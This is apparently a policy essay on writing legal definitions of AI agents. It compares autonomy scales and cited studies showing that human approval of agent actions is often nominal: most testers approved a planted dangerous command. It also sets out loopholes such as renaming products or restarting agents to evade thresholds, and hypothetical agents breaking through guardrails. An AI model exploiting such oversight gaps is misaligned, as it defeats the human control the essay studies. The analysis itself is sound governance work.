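The names of the roles can mislead. Feng and colleagues say that an agent which must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. But a reader could place an agent that asks before every command at level 4, because the user at that level is called an "approver", even though that user decides only in a few situations. A drafter who borrows this scale should copy the descriptions but not the names.

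Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model picks between paths, at the third it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", because the risks to people grow as users give up control.

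Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so whether this proposal would ban them depends on what counts as a constraint. A sealed computer with no network connection counts, but a developer could argue that a sentence asking the agent not to delete anything does too. An agent that can only use a fixed "send payment" tool stays below the top level even if it can empty a company's account.

### Applying a definition to real products

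Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to decide which products belonged in a public catalogue of agents, so their criteria are more concrete. The catalogue's first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), had applied Chan's four characteristics loosely. The second edition requires a product to meet all of these conditions:

- It works with little oversight, at level 2 or higher on Feng's scale.
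- It can take a broad instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- It chooses its own tools and has write access to a computer, meaning it can change things there.
- It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also had to be prominent enough and practical to study. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified. The prominence and practicality requirements excluded some of the other 65, so these figures do not show how many candidates the four conditions alone would exclude.

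The index's requirement for write access is the most useful for a legislator. Like NIST's focus on lasting changes outside the system, it excludes an assistant that only searches and summarises. Other conditions in the index suit a catalogue better than a law because they exclude tools that a company uses only internally and agents built for a single field, however much damage they could do.

Staufer and colleagues also found that one product can span several levels. Ordinary chat may be at level 1 while the same product's "deep research" mode is at level 3 or higher. They placed browser agents, which click and type on websites, at levels 4 to 5. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation. Both claims can be right because the scales differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level requires a system to perform all tasks without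 oversight, while Feng's requires only that the user's role be limited to watching the system or switching it off. A ban on "fully autonomous agents" might therefore cover nothing, or several products already on sale, depending on which scale the drafter had in mind.

### Objections and newer definitions

In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven legal and policy frameworks and object to treating autonomy as a scale. They think an agent differs in structure from a chatbot, which produces one answer and stops. An agent runs in a loop in which the model chooses a tool, the program runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. They warn that if regulators define agents as systems at the top two levels of a scale, level 3 systems get a safe harbour even though they already have the loop and the tools.

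An inspector can look for a loop and tools in the software, but that structure alone doesn't remove questions of degree, and Osmond and Jego's proposed definition still requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". It also describes an agent as operating within its instructions and guardrails. Read literally, this means that an agent that broke through its guardrails would no longer count as an agent, and the rule would stop covering it when coverage is most needed. Requirements for good behaviour belong among a rule's duties, where breaking them has consequences, rather than in its definition.

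Some writers still tie autonomy to learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, traces this to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge. A scope clause based on that idea would miss agents that can spend money without learning anything, the same weakness found in the French and Chinese descriptions of autonomous weapons.

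Two papers from November 2026 are more helpful to a drafter. The definition in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* covers systems whose actions "invoke other systems and change their state", which separates agents from chat assistants. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* keeps an agent's level of independence separate from the list of actions it may take. At level A0 the agent only observes, at A1 it proposes actions, at A2 it acts after a human approves, at A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass authority to other agents.

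### From targets to actions

Several of these scales draw on the one for cars, but none starts from the debate about weapons. The parallels below are inferences from that debate, not settled doctrine.

For AI agents, the equivalent of a weapon's critical functions is a short list of consequential actions: paying money, deleting or overwriting data, running code outside a sealed environment, and contacting outsiders. An agent that sorts search results by date, like a drone that flies itself home, works without a human but needs no special rule. The definition should join the listed actions with "or", since an agent that can only pay people may still do great damage.

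For an AI agent, the counterpart of a specific target is a specific action. If a shop manager approves a $40 refund to a named customer, the manager has selected that refund. If the manager permits refunds under $50 for damaged goods, that permission works like a target profile, and the agent finds the customers who match it. A list of twelve named customers would be a specific group, but "anyone whose parcel arrived late" would not, for the same reason that all tanks of one model are not a specific group of targets.

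A general permission can also become outdated, as Brazil feared would happen with a choice of target. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research that found a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, permission to email "the project team" means something different once a client has joined the mailing list.

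The drafter also has to specify which decision matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do) but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which commands to run). Each instruction led to about ten actions. An AI model sorted the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. If a rule depends only on whether "a human decides", one lawyer could point to the plan and another to the commands, and reach opposite answers about the same session.

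The other choices, about nominal reviewers, graduated duties and whether capability, design or use decides coverage, carry over to agents with little change.

### Where the comparison fails

A munition can do only a few things, but an agent with full use of a computer can do almost anything the computer can. Any list of consequential actions will therefore have gaps, and a user can unknowingly authorize many actions with a single approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script. A user who approves the command also approves whatever code is in the script.

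Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study of this problem in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests on four different screens, one of which linked each request to the cumulative effect of earlier actions. The best definition probably covers any lasting change outside the system and uses the list of actions as examples.

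A user can change an agent's autonomy with a setting. Some weapons also have such settings, like the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun, but a trained crew has orders about when to use it, whereas anyone with a coding agent may be able to turn off its approval prompts with a keystroke. A rule for makers could classify a product by the most autonomous setting it offers, as the Pentagon in effect does for weapons with two modes. A rule for businesses that use agents could depend on the setting they chose.

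One model can also run in many products, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools to a model can considerably change the system's profile. The definition should therefore apply to the model together with its tools and permissions. The rule should place at least some duties on whoever granted the permissions, since the laboratory that trained the model may not know about them.

Agents that start other agents are the hardest case for definitions based on human approval. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a human or an AI, so on a literal reading, an agent whose every step needs another agent's approval has low autonomy, even if no person is supervising. The drafter can prevent this by writing "person" instead of "user", as the Pentagon did when it defined an operator. Limits should also apply to the whole team of agents, because ten agents that can each spend $50 without asking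 can together spend $500.

### What people do when an agent asks

A definition that excludes agents that ask for approval depends on people reading the requests. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which can observe how customers use Claude Code but also sells it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of an Anthropic agent from late 2025 to early 2026, when the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

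The researchers also timed each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat. These times are a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same unattended work in less time.

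Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work, and advises governments not to require approval of every action. The company acknowledges that experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks that need more correction. Nearly all of this evidence is about software development, where people can test the result. A person supervising an agent that writes legal letters may find mistakes much harder to notice.

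Later figures make the approvals look even weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. Most requests are probably safe, but the company also ran a test that could expose a nominal reviewer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

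An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught six of those it missed, but neither stopped the other 110, about one in ten of all the commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. The results also supported a change Anthropic wanted to make. Still, smaller studies by others found similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests, and software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time.

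On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans began using the checker by default instead of asking a person. A definition based on human approval of each action would have brought many sessions under the rule that day, although the agent's abilities had not changed and, if the test results are a fair guide, the sessions had become safer. Such a definition is useful for assigning responsibility because it identifies who made the decision, but it is a poor measure of danger.

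By analogy with weapons, approving a plan gives a person less control than approving each action, because a plan leaves the details to the agent. Yet the figures on plans suggest that people examine them more carefully than individual actions. A drafter could require a person to approve the plan and the agent to ask again before any action that nobody could undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, so such requests could be rare enough for people to read.

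### Five systems and four definitions

A drafter can find many problems before adoption by applying the text to a few invented systems. Suppose an online shop uses these five:

1. A chat assistant searches the web and answers questions. It cannot change anything outside the chat.
2. A coding agent works on the shop's software and its live customer database, and asks a programmer before each command.
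3. The same coding agent runs with its questions turned off. It stops only when it is stuck.
4. A refund agent handles up to 500 complaints a day and pays up to $50 on each. It passes larger claims to an employee.
5. A lead agent receives a goal in the evening and starts a team of other agents, which work on the live database overnight. Staff can read a log and shut the team down, but cannot otherwise steer it.

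Here are four sample definitions of an AI agent:

- **Broad capability:** an AI system that can use software tools to access other computer systems.
- **Action selection:** an AI system that takes consequential actions without a person's approval of each instance.
- **Levels:** an AI system that operates at level four or above on Feng's scale.
- **Harm-based:** an AI system that could cause a loss of over $10,000 in one day without a person's approval.

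| System | Broad capability | Action selection | Levels | Harm-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with search | covered | no | no | no |
| Coding agent that asks | covered | no | no | no |
| Coding agent with asking off | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Refund agent | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| Overnight team | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| **Number covered** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

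Three of the definitions cover the same systems, but for different reasons. The refund agent meets the harm-based definition because 500 wrong refunds of $50 in a day would cost the shop $25,000. If the shop lowered the refund cap to $10, it could lose at most $5,000 a day, and the agent would no longer meet that definition. The agent would still meet the action-selection definition, because nobody approves the individual refunds.

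Changing one word in each definition separates them further.

| Definition | Change | Before | After | Systems that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capability | "access" to "alter" | 5 | 4 | chat assistant |
| Action selection | "instance" to "type" | 3 | 0 to 2 | refund agent, and perhaps the other two |
| Levels | "four" to "five" | 3 | 1 | refund agent, coding agent with asking off |
| Harm-based | "day" to "action" | 3 | 2 | refund agent |

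Changing "access" to "alter" improves the definition for most purposes, because it excludes only the system that cannot change anything. Changing "instance" to "type", however, makes the definition nearly useless. The shop has approved refunds under $50 as a type, so the refund agent is no longer covered. A lawyer could also argue that the programmer approved every type of command by turning off the coding agent's questions. If a court accepted that argument, the definition would cover nothing. Pakistan raised much the same objection in Geneva to a loose reading of "specific group of targets".

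Adding a word can also widen a definition. If the action-selection text covered a system that "can take" consequential actions without approval, it would include the coding agent that asks for approval, because the programmer can turn off those requests. The definition would then cover four systems instead of three.

Which count is right depends on the duty. Suppose the rule requires a log of consequential actions and the name of a responsible person. Both are cheap, and the test with dangerous commands suggests that a programmer's approval is weak protection, so the rule should cover four systems. An annual independent audit costs much more, and could apply only to the three that act without asking. A scope clause for the lighter duties might read:

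> An AI agent is an AI system, including any other systems it starts or directs, that can make a lasting change outside itself without a person approving that particular change. Examples are paying money, deleting data, running code and contacting outsiders. A system "can" do this if any setting available to its user allows it.

This definition still has weak points. Someone has to decide whether a change is lasting, and a script that pays invoices at midnight is exempt only if the law's definition of an AI system excludes it. A maker could also avoid the rule by removing the setting that turns off approval requests. Removing it would give people real control only if they read the requests, so the rule should state that an approval counts only when the person had enough information and time to assess the change.

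### Warning signs after adoption

A regulator may find that very few companies report being covered by its rule. As in New York City, it will not be able to tell why from the filings alone. It can compare its register with what companies advertise, then visit a random sample of the companies that filed nothing.

A register full of systems that nobody worries about is a sign that the definition is too broad. If most entries are chat assistants and calendar reminders, the definition probably depends on whether a system has access to tools, when it should depend on whether the system can make lasting changes. Many requests for exemptions would suggest the same problem. The regulator should narrow the definition before its staff start granting informal exceptions, because outsiders cannot check those.

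A company might rename its "agent" an "assistant" the month the rule takes effect, without changing the software or its permissions. A regulator can detect this more easily if it keeps old product pages. Staufer and colleagues avoided the problem in their index by judging whether a product was general-purpose from what it could do in practice, regardless of how its maker advertised it. A regulator could do the same. It could also look for products that change just enough to escape the rule, such as an agent that restarts after every second tool call because the rule applies only from the third.

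Reviewers can start approving requests out of habit even in a company that follows the rule exactly. The regulator can ask operators to repeat Anthropic's test on their own reviewers, early and late in a shift, and report the results. If reviewers refuse only one in twenty dangerous requests late in the shift, the operator should have to treat the system as one that acts without approval.
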